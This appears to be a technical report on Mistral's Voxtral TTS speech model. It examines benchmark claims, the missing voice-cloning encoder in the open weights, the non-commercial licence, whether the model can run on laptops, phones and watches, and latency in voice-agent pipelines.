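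The texts are a more promising explanation. Six out of seven of Mistral's texts had an intended emotion, so its test largely measured acting. The arena includes many plainer tasks, such as reading information to a customer, and character sequences with one correct reading, such as booking codes. A model that reads "I can't believe you did this!" convincingly could still misread a booking code. This would explain Gemini's results if Gemini is better at emotion than at ordinary reading. It fits Eleven v3's results less well, since v3 is ElevenLabs' expressive model and should have benefited from Mistral's choice of texts.

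The choice of voices could explain part of the remaining difference. People like some voices more than others, however well the model reads. Mistral used at most four voices from each company, so a single unpopular one could shift its result by several points. Artificial Analysis uses up to eight and lets providers request particular ones.

Mistral may also have tested an earlier build of Eleven v3 than the one in the Artificial Analysis arena. The arena gives that model's release date as February 2026, only weeks before Mistral published its results, and Mistral gives no version dates for any of the rivals. Artificial Analysis lists a materially updated model as a new entry and does not carry over votes from the old one.

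For ordinary English speech with a preset voice, the arena is the better guide because it has more votes and more varied texts, and its operators have no stake in the outcome. Its results support the claim that Voxtral TTS is about as good as Flash v2.5, but not that it matches Eleven v3. Mistral's test still provides some evidence about emotional speech, and the company's cloning test covers eight languages that the arena doesn't.

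### Newer models

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, released in April 2026, was third on the leaderboard by August, 175 points above the older Gemini model that Mistral tested. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus was second, at 1,227. Its family divides the work much as Voxtral TTS does, so that design probably isn't why Voxtral TTS ranks in the middle. Qwen3 TTS was 81st, at 915. Its developers report a codec that reproduces voices very accurately, but that evidently doesn't guarantee speech that listeners enjoy.

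Voxtral Mini TTS 3, which replaced the March model in October, is a separate system, and its results don't apply to the downloadable weights. Le Recul checked Mistral's claims for the Voxtral 3 family against measurements by Artificial Analysis and found real progress, but it also found that Mistral's full charts made several of the claimed first places less clear. Three of the four models in the family transcribe speech, so these findings are only partly about how the new voices sound.

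### Testing cloned voices independently

Artificial Analysis has a second arena that could provide a better check on Mistral's cloning result. In the Controlled Voice Arena, every model clones the same reference recordings, so none benefits from an attractive preset voice. The English set has eight professionally recorded speakers, and nine other languages have one man and one woman each. Of Voxtral's nine languages, the arena includes English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic, but not Dutch or Italian.

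Artificial Analysis gives each model the full reference recording if the model accepts it. Otherwise, it cuts the recording at a natural pause, typically to between 5 and 15 seconds. For languages other than English, it recruits native speakers as raters.

Artificial Analysis seems to have published no arena score for the March model, and Mistral's 68.4% still has no independent confirmation. Even a good score wouldn't fully confirm it, because the arena is designed to compare naturalness, audio quality, pronunciation, pacing and prosody, while Mistral also asked its annotators how much each clone resembled the speaker. To judge resemblance, listeners would need to hear the original recording along with the two clones. An outside laboratory would have to make the Voxtral clones with Mistral's hosted service, because the downloadable model can't clone a new voice.

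## What the open weights contain and what they leave out

The public download of Voxtral TTS contains the backbone, the flow-matching transformer, the codec's decoder and 20 preset voices. It doesn't contain the codec's encoder, so it can't clone a voice from a user's recording. Mistral offers cloning through its hosted service instead.

People use "open" for at least four properties of a model, and a model can have any of them without the others. The table shows how the March release does on each.

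| Property | What it lets outsiders do | Voxtral TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Run the model on their own computers | Yes, except for the encoder |
| A licence that allows commercial use | Use the model in a business | No |
| Published training data and code | Check what the model learned from, or train it again | No |
| A complete set of components | Use every function the developer advertises | No, because cloning doesn't work |

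### The published files

Mistral published the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files total 8.04 GB, nearly all of it in a single file of weights. The rest is a folder of preset voices, a 15 MB file for dividing text into tokens, and a few small files with settings and documentation.

Each preset voice is a small file that takes the place of a reference recording. In the compressed conversion by TrevorJS, these files are about 50 to 200 kilobytes each. Some names, such as "casual_male" and "casual_female", describe a way of speaking.

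Mistral describes the codec as symmetric, so the encoder should have about half of the codec's 300 million parameters, or less than 4% of the full model. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a user who supplies a recording gets an error message about "encoder weights which are not available in the open-source checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights). The public software already includes the cloning function that produces this error, so someone who had the encoder might need to change very little to use it.

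Fine-tuning the model on a new speaker also requires the missing encoder, because training compares the model's predictions with the tokens of real recordings, and only the encoder can produce those tokens. A developer could fine-tune the model on speech it generated itself, since those tokens already exist, but that wouldn't teach it a new person's voice.

The missing encoder also makes the published speed tests harder to repeat. Mistral ran them with a 10-second reference recording, but anyone testing the download has to use a preset voice, which may be based on a longer or shorter recording.

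### How Mistral and the press described the release

In the abstract of its technical paper, Mistral says the model can generate speech "from as little as 3 seconds of reference audio" and ends by announcing the release of "the model weights". Mistral doesn't mention the missing encoder in the abstract or the conclusion, so a reader could reasonably expect to clone voices with the download.

Mistral's other descriptions vary in clarity. In its launch announcement, Mistral calls the download "a model with several reference voices", which is accurate but easy to overlook. In the model card, the description published with the files, it advertises "20 preset voices and easy adaptation to new voices" in a single line. Elsewhere on the card, it directs users to its AI Studio for "voice customization". On the documentation page, Mistral lists voice cloning as a feature just above the entry for the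 downloadable weights.

Some journalists accepted the broader descriptions of the release. VentureBeat reported that Mistral was releasing "the full model weights" and that companies could use the model without sending any audio to a third party. In the same interview, Pierre Stock called the model "open source". The Decoder wrote in its headline that Mistral's "first open-weight TTS model" cloned voices from three seconds of audio. Slator later correctly reported that the download has fixed voices and that customers need Mistral's platform for anything else. It also reported that developers on Reddit had complained about the lack of customisation and the licence.

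Mistral does not explain in the paper, the announcement or the model card why it left out the encoder. vLLM's guide says only that cloning is "gated upstream", meaning the restriction comes from Mistral, not vLLM.

Mistral may have withheld the encoder for safety, because a public encoder would let people clone voices without supervision. It may also have had a commercial reason, since customers who want cloning have to pay for the hosted service. Mistral later withheld the weights of its three Voxtral 3 transcription models too. Those models can't clone voices, so fear of cloning can't explain that choice, which gives some support to the commercial explanation. But Mistral made that choice seven months later, and both reasons may have played a part in March.

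### The non-commercial licence

CC BY-NC 4.0 is a standard Creative Commons licence. People may copy, share and adapt the material if they credit its creator and don't use it primarily for commercial advantage or payment. A university can use Voxtral TTS to study how people hear synthetic speech, and a hobbyist can have it read articles aloud at home. An insurance company can't use it to answer customers' calls, even on its own servers.

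Mistral had released all earlier public Voxtral weights under Apache 2.0. The insurer could download Voxtral Realtime and use it to transcribe its calls, but to answer them with Voxtral TTS, it would need Mistral's hosted service or a separate agreement.

The licence's ban on commercial use probably also deters hosting companies, which charge for access to other developers' models. At one point, the model's Hugging Face page showed 86,736 downloads in a month, but none of the hosting companies that work with the site offered it.

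Mistral attributes the licence to the model's preset voices. According to the model card, the voice recordings come from datasets under CC BY-NC 4.0, such as EARS, CML-TTS, IndicVoices-R and Arabic Natural Audio, and the model "inherits the same license".

This explains the restriction on the voices better than the restriction on the model. The voices are in a separate folder, so Mistral could have applied the non-commercial licence to that folder and released the weights under Apache 2.0. It would have a stronger reason to restrict the weights if it had also trained the model on these datasets, but the model card doesn't say that it did. The apparent draft of the launch announcement still named Apache 2.0, but it doesn't show why Mistral restricted the model. Mistral may have realised late that the voices came with restrictions, or it may have decided late to charge businesses.

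Mistral had restricted other models before. Its 2025 documentation page *Model weights* lists the programming model Codestral under a "non-production" licence, and Ministral 8B, Mistral Large and Pixtral Large under a research licence. On the same page, Mistral invites companies to contact it to buy a commercial licence.

The owner of a work released under CC BY-NC can still sell commercial licences to it. If the non-commercial restriction on Voxtral TTS comes from other organisations' datasets, Mistral can license its own weights to a business but may not be able to license the 20 voices included in the download. The business would then need different voices.

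### Training data and code

Mistral described its methods in detail, but it didn't publish the training recordings, say where they came from or give how many hours they total. vLLM provides code for running the model, but Mistral hasn't released its training code.

Mistral's policy, according to its help site, is not to disclose training datasets or "training logic", in order to protect its intellectual property and maintain the quality of its models. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

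The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. Mistral's summary for Ministral 3 3B, the language model behind Voxtral's backbone, has a C for both transparency and usefulness. The French developer Pleias has an A+ on both for two of its models.

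The Ministral summary covers the earlier language model, not the speech that Mistral used to train Voxtral TTS. AIAL lists no Voxtral model among the summaries it found or those it considers missing. The rule may not apply to a model that only generates speech, although AIAL's lists include a few speech models from other companies.

Users therefore can't find out whose voices the model learned from or whether those people agreed. They also can't check whether weak results in a language such as Dutch come from a shortage of recordings.

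### Whether a company can own its voice system

In its launch announcement, Mistral offers Voxtral TTS to "enterprises looking to own their voice AI stack", meaning all the software behind a spoken service. As VentureBeat set out the argument, major competitors rent out their voices, while a company using Voxtral TTS could run the model itself, adapt it, keep its recordings private and pay less at scale.

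A company can run the model itself using the public files. It needs a suitable graphics processor, but no text or audio has to leave its network.

Using the model for business is not possible under the public licence, so the company has to get a commercial one from Mistral.

A company will often want a particular voice too, such as that of the actor in its advertisements. The download can't provide this, so the company has to use the hosted service and send Mistral the actor's recording and every text it wants spoken. The German site KIberblick reported in an October 2026 article on Voxtral 3 that Mistral keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days to detect abuse. Paying customers can ask Mistral to keep nothing, and Mistral decides on each request individually.

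Mistral could provide a custom voice without handing over the encoder. The model already uses files prepared in advance for its preset voices, so Mistral could convert the actor's recording once and send the resulting file to the company, which could then generate speech in that voice on its own servers.

Stock told VentureBeat that Mistral has "no trouble and no problem actually giving the weights to the enterprise" and that it helps customers adapt its models. He said that afterwards Mistral sees neither the weights nor the customer's data. This private arrangement could include a commercial licence and the missing encoder. Stock presented open weights as the reason Mistral can work this way, but a developer can also give a customer private weights under a contract, as Mistral offers to do with Voxtral 3.

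The best argument for downloading the model is that it should remain available to whoever has a copy. Mistral deprecated the hosted version after only seven months, but Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for people who follow their terms, so a university can keep using the March model for as long as it likes. For a company with a commercial licence, the contract determines whether its right to use the model ends when it stops paying.

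The claim about cost depends on how busy the system is. Mistral tested the model on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre processor. It generated 119 characters a second for a single user and 1,431 a second for 32 users at once. That is about 430,000 characters an hour for one user and 5.15 million for 32. At the March price of $16 per million characters, the hosted service would charge about $7 and $82 for those amounts.

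Renting an H200 usually costs a few dollars an hour. A call centre that keeps the processor busy could save a lot, while a company with a few calls a day would pay mostly for idle time. Either would also have to pay staff to run the system and pay a negotiated price for the commercial licence.

To own its voice system in the sense Mistral advertises, a company would therefore need to obtain:

- a commercial licence for the weights
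- the encoder, or its chosen voice already converted into a file
- preset voices that it may use commercially, if it doesn't supply its own
- Mistral's help or training tools, if it wants to fine-tune the model on its own recordings

Mistral may be willing to supply all of these, but none of them comes with the public download.

### Open-weight rivals

In January 2026, Alibaba released its Qwen3-TTS voice-cloning models with all the parts needed to use them, including their codecs, which it calls tokenizers. Willison, in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, quotes Alibaba's statement that the models and codecs are under Apache 2.0. A business can therefore download Qwen3-TTS, clone a voice on its own computer and use the result commercially, provided it has the right to use that voice.

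Willison, a programmer, tried the cloning in his web browser. He recorded himself reading the biography on his website and had the model read Alibaba's announcement in his voice. He warned that anyone with a graphics processor and a few gigabytes of memory, or even just a browser, can now clone voices.

Qwen3-TTS has three of the four properties in the table at the start of this section. It lacks the third because Alibaba didn't release the model's training recordings. Listeners ranked it well below Voxtral TTS in the August arena, but the arena compared only preset English voices, so the ranking doesn't show which model they would prefer for a cloned voice.

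*Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) compares the licences of several downloadable speech models. Fish Audio's Drama 3, released in October 2026, has public weights and covers 83 languages. Businesses can use it for free only while their total revenue is below $500,000 a year, and anyone who wants to sell it as a hosted voice service needs a separate licence.

These terms don't necessarily apply to Fish Audio's S2 Pro, the highest-ranked open-weight model in the August arena. Developers often change licences between models, as Mistral did, so a company has to check the terms of the exact version it plans to use.

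A permissive licence doesn't guarantee cloning either. Soprano, an English speech model with about 80 million parameters, is under Apache 2.0 but has no cloning function. Unlike Mistral with Voxtral TTS, Soprano's developers don't advertise one.

### Voxtral 3 and self-deployment

Le Recul found that Mistral has not published weights for Voxtral Mini TTS 3. Bartlett also found nothing from the new generation on Hugging Face in late October, and described the speech model as available only through Mistral's API. Mistral's *Models Overview* describes the language model Mistral Large 4 as "open-weight" but doesn't use that label for the new speech model.

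Mistral also offers Voxtral 3 "for self-deployment on your own infrastructure", an option Bartlett's description leaves out. A hospital could use this to keep patients' conversations on its own servers and get a newer model that includes cloning. Le Recul notes that all four Voxtral 3 models are still public previews, so Mistral may change them before the final release.

Self-deployment lets a paying customer choose where the model runs, but it doesn't make the weights open. Outside researchers can't download the model to test it, and developers can't build on it without an agreement.

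## Running the model on laptops, phones and watches

A compressed copy of Voxtral TTS takes up about 3 GB of memory, and at least one version generates speech faster than real time on Apple computers. Some high-end phones have enough memory for it but would probably struggle to generate speech as fast as they play it. Current watches have too little memory.

At launch, Mistral's Pierre Stock made broader claims, telling TechCrunch that the model "can fit on a smartwatch, a smartphone, a laptop, or other edge devices", according to OODA Loop's *Mistral releases a new open-source model for speech generation*. Edge devices run software themselves instead of on a distant server. Stock also told VentureBeat that the compressed model needs three gigabytes of memory, runs on "any laptop or any smartphone" and keeps up with speech even on "super old chips". SiliconANGLE was more cautious, listing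 modern laptops, mid-range desktop graphics processors and "some high-end mobile devices at high compression".

To be useful on a device, the model has to fit in memory, generate speech at least as fast as it plays, and still sound good after compression.

### Fitting the model into memory

Mistral published the weights in BF16, a format that uses 2 bytes per weight. The model's four billion weights therefore take up 8 GB, which is the size of the main file in the download.

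Weight quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. The version by TrevorJS divides most of the weights into blocks of 32. Each weight gets 4 bits, enough for 16 levels, and each block has a 16-bit scale that sets the distance between levels. The average is:

(32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits per weight

If the weight farthest from zero in a block is −0.16, a scale of 0.02 lets the block hold multiples of 0.02 from −0.16 to 0.14, so a weight of 0.053 is rounded to 0.06. Mistral trained the model to work with the codec's rounding of each frame, but the community versions round the weights only after training.

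The table compares the original with two community conversions, one by TrevorJS and one for CrispASR.

| Version | Bits for most weights | File size |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's original | 16 | 8.0 GB |
| CrispASR, 8-bit | About 8 | 4.3 GB |
| TrevorJS | 4.5 | 2.67 GB |
| CrispASR, 4-bit | Between 4 and 5 | 2.4 GB |

At 4.5 bits each, four billion weights would take up 2.25 GB. TrevorJS's file is larger mainly because it stores the codec decoder's roughly 150 million weights at 32 bits each, which takes about 0.6 GB.

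The program also needs working memory, because the backbone keeps intermediate results for every earlier frame instead of recomputing them. A rough estimate from the size of its layers is about 0.1 MB per frame, or 160 MB for two minutes of speech.

*voxtral-mcp*, a program by the developer Vincweb that lets AI coding assistants speak on a Mac, uses a 4-bit version of the model and about 3 GB of memory. This supports Stock's figure, but only for about 4 bits per weight, because an 8-bit copy needs more than 4 GB.

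In its model card, Mistral calls for a graphics processor with at least 16 GB of memory because of the model's size and BF16 format. The uncompressed weights alone would fill an 8 GB card.

vLLM's guide asks for 24 GB. In its reference run on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, the software took up about 20.5 GB at start-up, of which 18.95 GB was for generating tokens and 1.55 GB for the codec. The weights account for less than half of this. Most of the rest is probably space that vLLM reserves in advance for the intermediate results of many simultaneous requests, which a single user doesn't need.

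### Estimating the speed

The model generates 12.5 frames a second, so for each frame a device has 80 milliseconds to run the backbone once and take the smaller transformer through eight guided steps.

The weights are far too large for the small, fast memory inside a phone or laptop processor. The device has to read them from main memory for every pass, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data main memory can deliver per second.

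Mistral hasn't published a calculation for small devices. The table gives a rough estimate based on Mistral's component sizes and 4.5 bits per weight.

| Component | Weights | Data per reading | Readings per frame | Data per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 3.0 billion | 1.69 GB | 1 | 1.69 GB |
| Flow-matching transformer | 0.39 billion | 0.22 GB | 8 | 1.76 GB |
| Total | | | | 3.45 GB |

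3.45 GB × 12.5 frames ≈ 43 GB per second

The backbone's total leaves out 0.4 billion weights in the table of text tokens, because the model looks up only the rows it needs. The estimate also assumes that the two guidance passes in each step share one reading of the weights. A program that runs the passes separately would need about 65 GB per second.

The backbone is nearly eight times the size of the flow-matching transformer, but the two need about the same amount of data per frame because the transformer runs eight steps per frame. Cutting those steps to three would reduce the total data rate from 43 to about 29 GB per second.

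The next table compares 43 GB per second with the peak bandwidth of several devices. The watch figure is based on the specifications Ubergizmo (2026) lists for Qualcomm's Snapdragon Wear Elite, a watch chip announced in March 2026. Its memory connection is 16 bits wide and runs at up to "6,400 MHz", which in memory specifications usually means 6.4 billion transfers a second. At 2 bytes per transfer, that is 12.8 GB per second.

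| Device | Peak bandwidth | Best possible RTF |
|---|---|---|
| Watch with Snapdragon Wear Elite | 12.8 GB/s | 3.4 |
| Laptop with dual-channel DDR3-1600 memory, common around 2013 | 25.6 GB/s | 1.7 |
| Apple laptop with the first M1 chip (2020) | 68 GB/s | 0.6 |
| High-end phone with 64-bit LPDDR5X-9600 memory | 76.8 GB/s | 0.6 |

These estimates are best cases, because they leave out the codec and no program uses the full bandwidth all the time. Even so, a laptop from 2013 couldn't generate speech in real time, and cutting the steps from eight to three wouldn't change that. Stock's remark about "super old chips" is therefore too broad, unless Mistral has an unpublished version that is much more heavily compressed.

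### Measurements on computers

*voxtral-mcp* generates speech about 2.4 times as fast as real time (an RTF of about 0.42) on Apple's M-series chips, though Vincweb doesn't say which chip produced this figure. That speed needs about 103 GB per second of memory bandwidth by the estimate above, which is more than the first M1 can deliver, so generation is probably slower on the oldest supported Macs. The program doesn't run on Intel Macs, and Vincweb recommends 16 GB of memory, which leaves room for other software.

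The first sound arrives after about two seconds, compared with Mistral's figure of 70 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. One reason is that the program generates audio in chunks of about two seconds by default, and each chunk takes about 0.8 seconds to generate at 2.4 times real-time speed.

TrevorJS tested a different 4-bit version on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers. The RTF was 1.61 with eight steps, meaning that ten seconds of speech took about 16 seconds to generate. It fell to 1.24 with four steps and about 1.0 with three. TrevorJS writes the first figure as "1.61x", which can be misread as a speed-up.

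The DGX Spark has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second, which would allow an RTF of about 0.16. TrevorJS's program was ten times slower, so software probably limited its speed more than memory bandwidth did. Software changes also helped in a data centre, where Mistral cut the RTF from 0.258 to 0.103 by preparing the flow-matching operations in advance instead of launching them one by one.

The same 4-bit weights can also run entirely in a web browser, so the text never leaves the user's computer. TrevorJS split the file into six parts of up to 512 MB to get around a browser limit. The browser version has no published speed, but most laptops have weaker graphics processors than the DGX Spark, so it would probably run slower than real time at the default eight steps.

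*Vireo TTS 3B MLX mixed4bit* describes the compression of a speech model similar in size to Voxtral TTS. The uncompressed version had a real-time factor (RTF) of 2.44 on an Apple computer, too slow for live speech. The developers quantized the weights to a mixture of 4 and 8 bits and pruned the model (removed some of its parts). This reduced the RTF to 0.87 and peak memory use from 7.0 to 3.0 GB.

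Compression shrank the weights by a factor of 2.8, from 5.9 to 2.1 GB, and sped up generation by the same factor, as expected if memory bandwidth limits the speed. The compressed version produced its first sound in about 0.3 seconds when cloning a voice, so a model of this size doesn't have to take two seconds to start speaking on a Mac.

### Phones

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Voxtral TTS on a phone. The closest substitute is a test of Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta language model about the size of Voxtral's backbone. The test appears in *Inference Time*, by Software Mansion, which makes tools for running AI models in phone apps.

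Memory was already a problem in that test. Of five phones, only the OnePlus 12 could run the uncompressed model. The iPhone 17 Pro, Galaxy S24 and OnePlus 12 ran both compressed versions, while the iPhone 16 Pro ran one and had too little memory for the other. The iPhone SE 3, which Apple released in 2022, couldn't run any version. Voxtral TTS is larger than the model tested, so the claim that it can run on "any smartphone" is very unlikely to be true.

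The test also gives an idea of Voxtral's speed, because a language model needs one pass for each token, just as Voxtral's backbone needs one for each frame. The iPhone 17 Pro generated 17.2 tokens a second with the faster compressed version, or one about every 58 milliseconds. That would leave 22 of each frame's 80 milliseconds for the eight flow-matching steps. But those steps read slightly more data than the backbone does, so they would take about 60 milliseconds at the same rate. Each frame would then take almost 120 milliseconds, for an RTF of about 1.5.

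The table repeats this calculation for the other phones. The first column of figures contains Software Mansion's measurements, and the other two are estimates.

| Phone | Llama tokens per second | Estimated Voxtral RTF, 8 steps | Estimated Voxtral RTF, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 12 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 17.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Galaxy S24 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

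None of the four would keep up at the default setting. The estimates may be too pessimistic, because Software Mansion ran the language models on the phones' main processors, and a graphics processor might be faster.

The choice of software also affects speed. *pocket-tts for Apple Core AI* reports RTFs of 0.128 and 0.399 for two ways of running Pocket TTS, a small speech model from Kyutai, on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. A similar speedup would be more than enough for Voxtral TTS to run in real time on the latest iPhones.

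But *VoxCPM-0.5B*, another conversion, reports an RTF near 1.0 on an iPhone, meaning that generating speech takes about as long as playing it, for a model with an eighth as many parameters as Voxtral TTS. It recommends generating about a second of audio before playback starts, to avoid gaps. Reaching real time with Voxtral TTS would therefore take heavy compression, carefully optimised software and probably fewer flow-matching steps.

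Some phone apps can clone voices without a server, which the public Voxtral download can't do on any device. heise online's *Echovo brings AI speech synthesis entirely to the iPhone* describes an app with two 1.9 GB models, one of which can clone voices. The models have the same names as two versions of Qwen3-TTS, Base and CustomVoice. The reviewer found that clones captured the melody of a person's speech quite well but were weaker on accents and dialects. Generation was sometimes faster than real time, depending on the device, but the review's example is a Mac with an M4 Pro chip, not a phone.

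### Watches

No one has documented running Voxtral TTS on a watch, and current watches probably have too little memory for it. Samsung's Galaxy Watch8 and Google's Pixel Watch 4, both from 2025, each have 2 GB. The smaller of the two 4-bit files in the table above is 2.4 GB, and a watch also needs memory for its operating system and other apps.

Stock may have meant that the model fits in a watch's storage, which is often 32 GB. But storage is much slower than memory, so a watch that read the weights from storage for every frame would take seconds to produce each 80 milliseconds of sound.

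Newer chips are still not powerful enough for Voxtral TTS. Qualcomm says the Snapdragon Wear Elite supports models with 2 billion parameters, half as many as Voxtral TTS has. Android Authority reports a speed of up to 10 tokens a second, but Voxtral's larger backbone has to make 12.5 passes a second, plus the flow-matching steps. According to heise online, Qualcomm lists text-to-speech among the chip's intended uses, but presumably has smaller models in mind.

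Qualcomm's speed figure fits the bandwidth estimate. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model with 2 billion parameters takes up about 1.1 GB, and memory with a bandwidth of 12.8 GB per second could deliver all of it about 11 times a second.

The chip has plenty of computing power by comparison, since Qualcomm rates it at up to 12 trillion operations per second and Voxtral TTS needs roughly half a trillion. Storing each weight in 2 bits would shrink the model to about 1 GB, which might fit in a 2 GB watch. But the watch would still have to read about 19 GB per second, and each weight could take only four values, which would probably damage the speech badly.

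A watch can play speech that a phone or server generates, but this works with a speech model of any size.

### How compression affects the sound

Neither TrevorJS nor the makers of the CrispASR conversion have published a listening test of compressed Voxtral TTS, or a word error rate from a standard test. The CrispASR page calls the 8-bit version "higher quality" than the 4-bit one but gives no scores. TrevorJS's evidence is one sentence that Whisper transcribed correctly.

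One sentence isn't enough to judge a compressed model's accuracy. When SGLang-Omni's developers tested the uncompressed model on 1,088 sentences, at least half had no errors, while the worst had a word error rate of 43%. A compressed model could easily get one sentence right and still make twice as many mistakes overall as the uncompressed one. Running the same 1,088 sentences through a 4-bit version with the same preset voice would give a direct comparison.

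There are reasons to expect good results at 4 bits. The compressed version of Vireo has a word error rate of 0.93%, so a speech model of similar size can remain intelligible. Rounding the acoustic values may also absorb some of the compression errors. If compression changes a value from 0.42 to 0.44, it still rounds to 0.4, but a value changed from 0.44 to 0.46 rounds to 0.5.

Listeners would have to compare recordings from the compressed and uncompressed models to tell whether compression has made a voice flatter or rougher. The listening tests of Voxtral TTS so far don't include the community versions.

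### Much smaller models

Kokoro, which came close to Voxtral TTS in the Artificial Analysis arena, has only 82 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up about 164 MB, which would leave most of the memory free on a watch with 2 GB.

vllm-mlx, a project for running AI models on Macs, measured Kokoro on an M1 Max, a laptop chip from 2021. It generated speech 11.9 times as fast as real time at 16 bits and 15.5 times at 4 bits. Quantization helped much less than it did with Vireo, probably because reading the weights takes up only a small part of the time in such a small model.

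Pocket TTS has about 100 million parameters. In the faster iPhone test, it read a 148-word paragraph almost eight times as fast as real time and used at most 169 MB of memory. That test used a version without voice cloning, which the Voxtral download also lacks.

Even small models can be too slow on a weak processor. Pocket TTS is only about a fortieth the size of Voxtral TTS. *Pocket TTS Demo* runs it on a Raspberry Pi Compute Module 4, a small, cheap computer from 2020, to give a desktop robot a voice. The computer takes about ten seconds to generate two seconds of speech, so the robot has to pause before it speaks.

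For an English screen reader or navigation app on a phone, Kokoro or Pocket TTS is therefore the more practical choice. Voxtral TTS supports German, Dutch and Arabic, which are not among the eight languages the vllm-mlx page lists for Kokoro.

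## Use in voice assistants and customer support

Mistral markets Voxtral TTS mainly for voice agents, which usually run on servers. The model only generates the agent's speech, so the quality of a phone call also depends on the components that recognize the caller's speech, select the next step and carry out actions in other software, and on how quickly data passes between all of them.

### One support call, step by step

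Mistral's launch announcement includes a sample reply from a support agent to a customer who has noticed an unexpected charge. A call that leads to this reply could go as follows:

1. The customer says, "There's a charge on March 22nd that I don't recognise." A transcription model turns the speech into text while the customer is still talking.
2. The software decides that the customer has finished and sends the text to a language model.
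3. The language model makes a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something. The company's software looks up the account and reports that the charge is a temporary hold for a subscription upgrade.
4. The language model writes an answer, and Voxtral TTS speaks it.
5. The customer interrupts with "Yes, cancel it." The software stops the playback and sends the new request to the language model.

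The language model has to write text that works when spoken. Costa (2026), in *Designing a speech-to-speech assistant*, builds an assistant from Mistral's models and instructs the language model to keep its answers short and avoid Markdown formatting. Costa also describes an optional moderation step that can block harmful text before it becomes speech.

Agents often say something during a lookup so the customer isn't left waiting in silence. Mistral's sample reply uses "Let me pull up your account details" for this.

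A 356-character reply takes about 29 seconds to say, so many customers would interrupt it. Voxtral TTS can generate the whole reply in about three seconds, so most of the audio is still waiting to be played when the customer speaks. The software has to discard this audio. It should also record where the reply stopped, because otherwise the language model may respond as if the customer had heard all of it.

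Cloudflare's developer kit for voice agents splits answers into sentences and generates speech for each one separately. If the caller speaks, it cancels the rest of the answer. But the caller may not mean to interrupt, and may only be coughing or saying "mm-hm" to show that they are listening. MaiAgent's *Voice Agent* describes two settings that address this, a minimum length of speech and a minimum number of words. A two-word minimum would let the agent continue after the caller says "right", but the agent would also ignore "stop".

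### Pipelines and direct speech models

Developers call a chain of separate models a pipeline or cascade. The alternative is a single model that takes in and produces audio, such as Kyutai's Moshi or OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. Such a model can manage interruptions itself and respond to how something is said. A plain transcript of "that's fine" looks the same whether the customer is satisfied or furious. MaiAgent's two settings work only with a pipeline.

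A pipeline produces text at every stage, so a company can check an account number, filter an answer or keep a written record. The company can also replace one model without changing the others. Anam, which makes animated faces for voice agents, published a demonstration that uses Deepgram for transcription and Mistral's models for the answers and the voice.

The disadvantages of a pipeline are extra delay and errors that carry over from one model to the next. If the transcription model gets a digit wrong, the language model may look up the wrong account. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* notes that each transfer between services adds transmission and processing time. A pipeline still suits account support, where checking what the agent is about to do matters more than detecting every change in the customer's mood. For a language tutor, a direct model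 may be better.

### The delay before a reply

*Understanding latency*, a guide from the voice-agent company Vapi, treats the delay a caller experiences as roughly the time each stage takes, added together, plus the time the reply takes to travel back. The table gives an example for a simple question that needs no tool call.

| Part of the delay | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's audio reaches the server | 50 ms | Assumption |
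| The software waits to see if the caller has finished | 400 ms | Example setting for Voxtral 3 |
| The language model writes its first sentence | 350 ms | Assumption |
| Voxtral TTS produces its first audio | 70 ms | Mistral's test with one user |
| The audio reaches the caller | 50 ms | Assumption |
| Total | 920 ms | |

The 400-millisecond pause comes from a code example by LiveKit, whose software carries live audio between callers and agents. In the table, transcription is assumed to finish during this pause.

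Voxtral TTS accounts for less than 8% of the total delay, while the pause to confirm that the user has finished speaking accounts for 43%. Soniox's *Speech-to-text latency* also says that this pause is often the largest part of the delay, and that advertised transcription times under 200 milliseconds almost never include it. Deepgram's *Measuring streaming latency* calls the time from the end of speech to its detection "the critical metric for voice agent applications".

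An agent that waits for a shorter pause replies faster but is more likely to cut people off, for example when they read out a long number in groups. According to Le Recul, Voxtral 3's live transcription model detects whether the caller has finished from the meaning of the sentence as well as its sound. Mistral's earlier live transcription model didn't detect this on the server, so anyone who combined it with Voxtral TTS in March needed another component to do so.

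Faster transcription is also somewhat less accurate. In Mistral's test of 35 languages, reported in DualMedia's *Voxtral 3: create an AI voice agent with Mistral* (2026), the live model had a word error rate of 7.4% with a 240-millisecond delay and 5.7% with a 2,400-millisecond delay, which is longer than most callers would accept.

Mistral says a Voxtral 3 agent completes each turn in less than a second. The example suggests this is realistic for simple questions. If the agent also needs half a second to look up an account and another 350 milliseconds to write an answer from the result, the user waits almost 1.8 seconds unless the agent says something in the meantime.

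Voxtral TTS needs a complete text before it can start, so the agent has to wait for the language model to finish at least one sentence. According to Mistral's documentation, Voxtral 3 can speak text while the language model is still generating it. Starting speech earlier in this way could save more time than using a faster speech model.

### Serving many callers from one processor

Mistral's 70-millisecond figure is for one user on an otherwise idle H200 processor. Mistral's technical paper also gives results for 16 and 32 simultaneous requests, each with 500 characters of text and a 10-second reference recording.

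| Simultaneous requests | Latency | RTF | Characters per second, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 ms | 0.103 | 119 |
| 16 | 331 ms | 0.237 | 879 |
| 32 | 552 ms | 0.302 | 1,431 |

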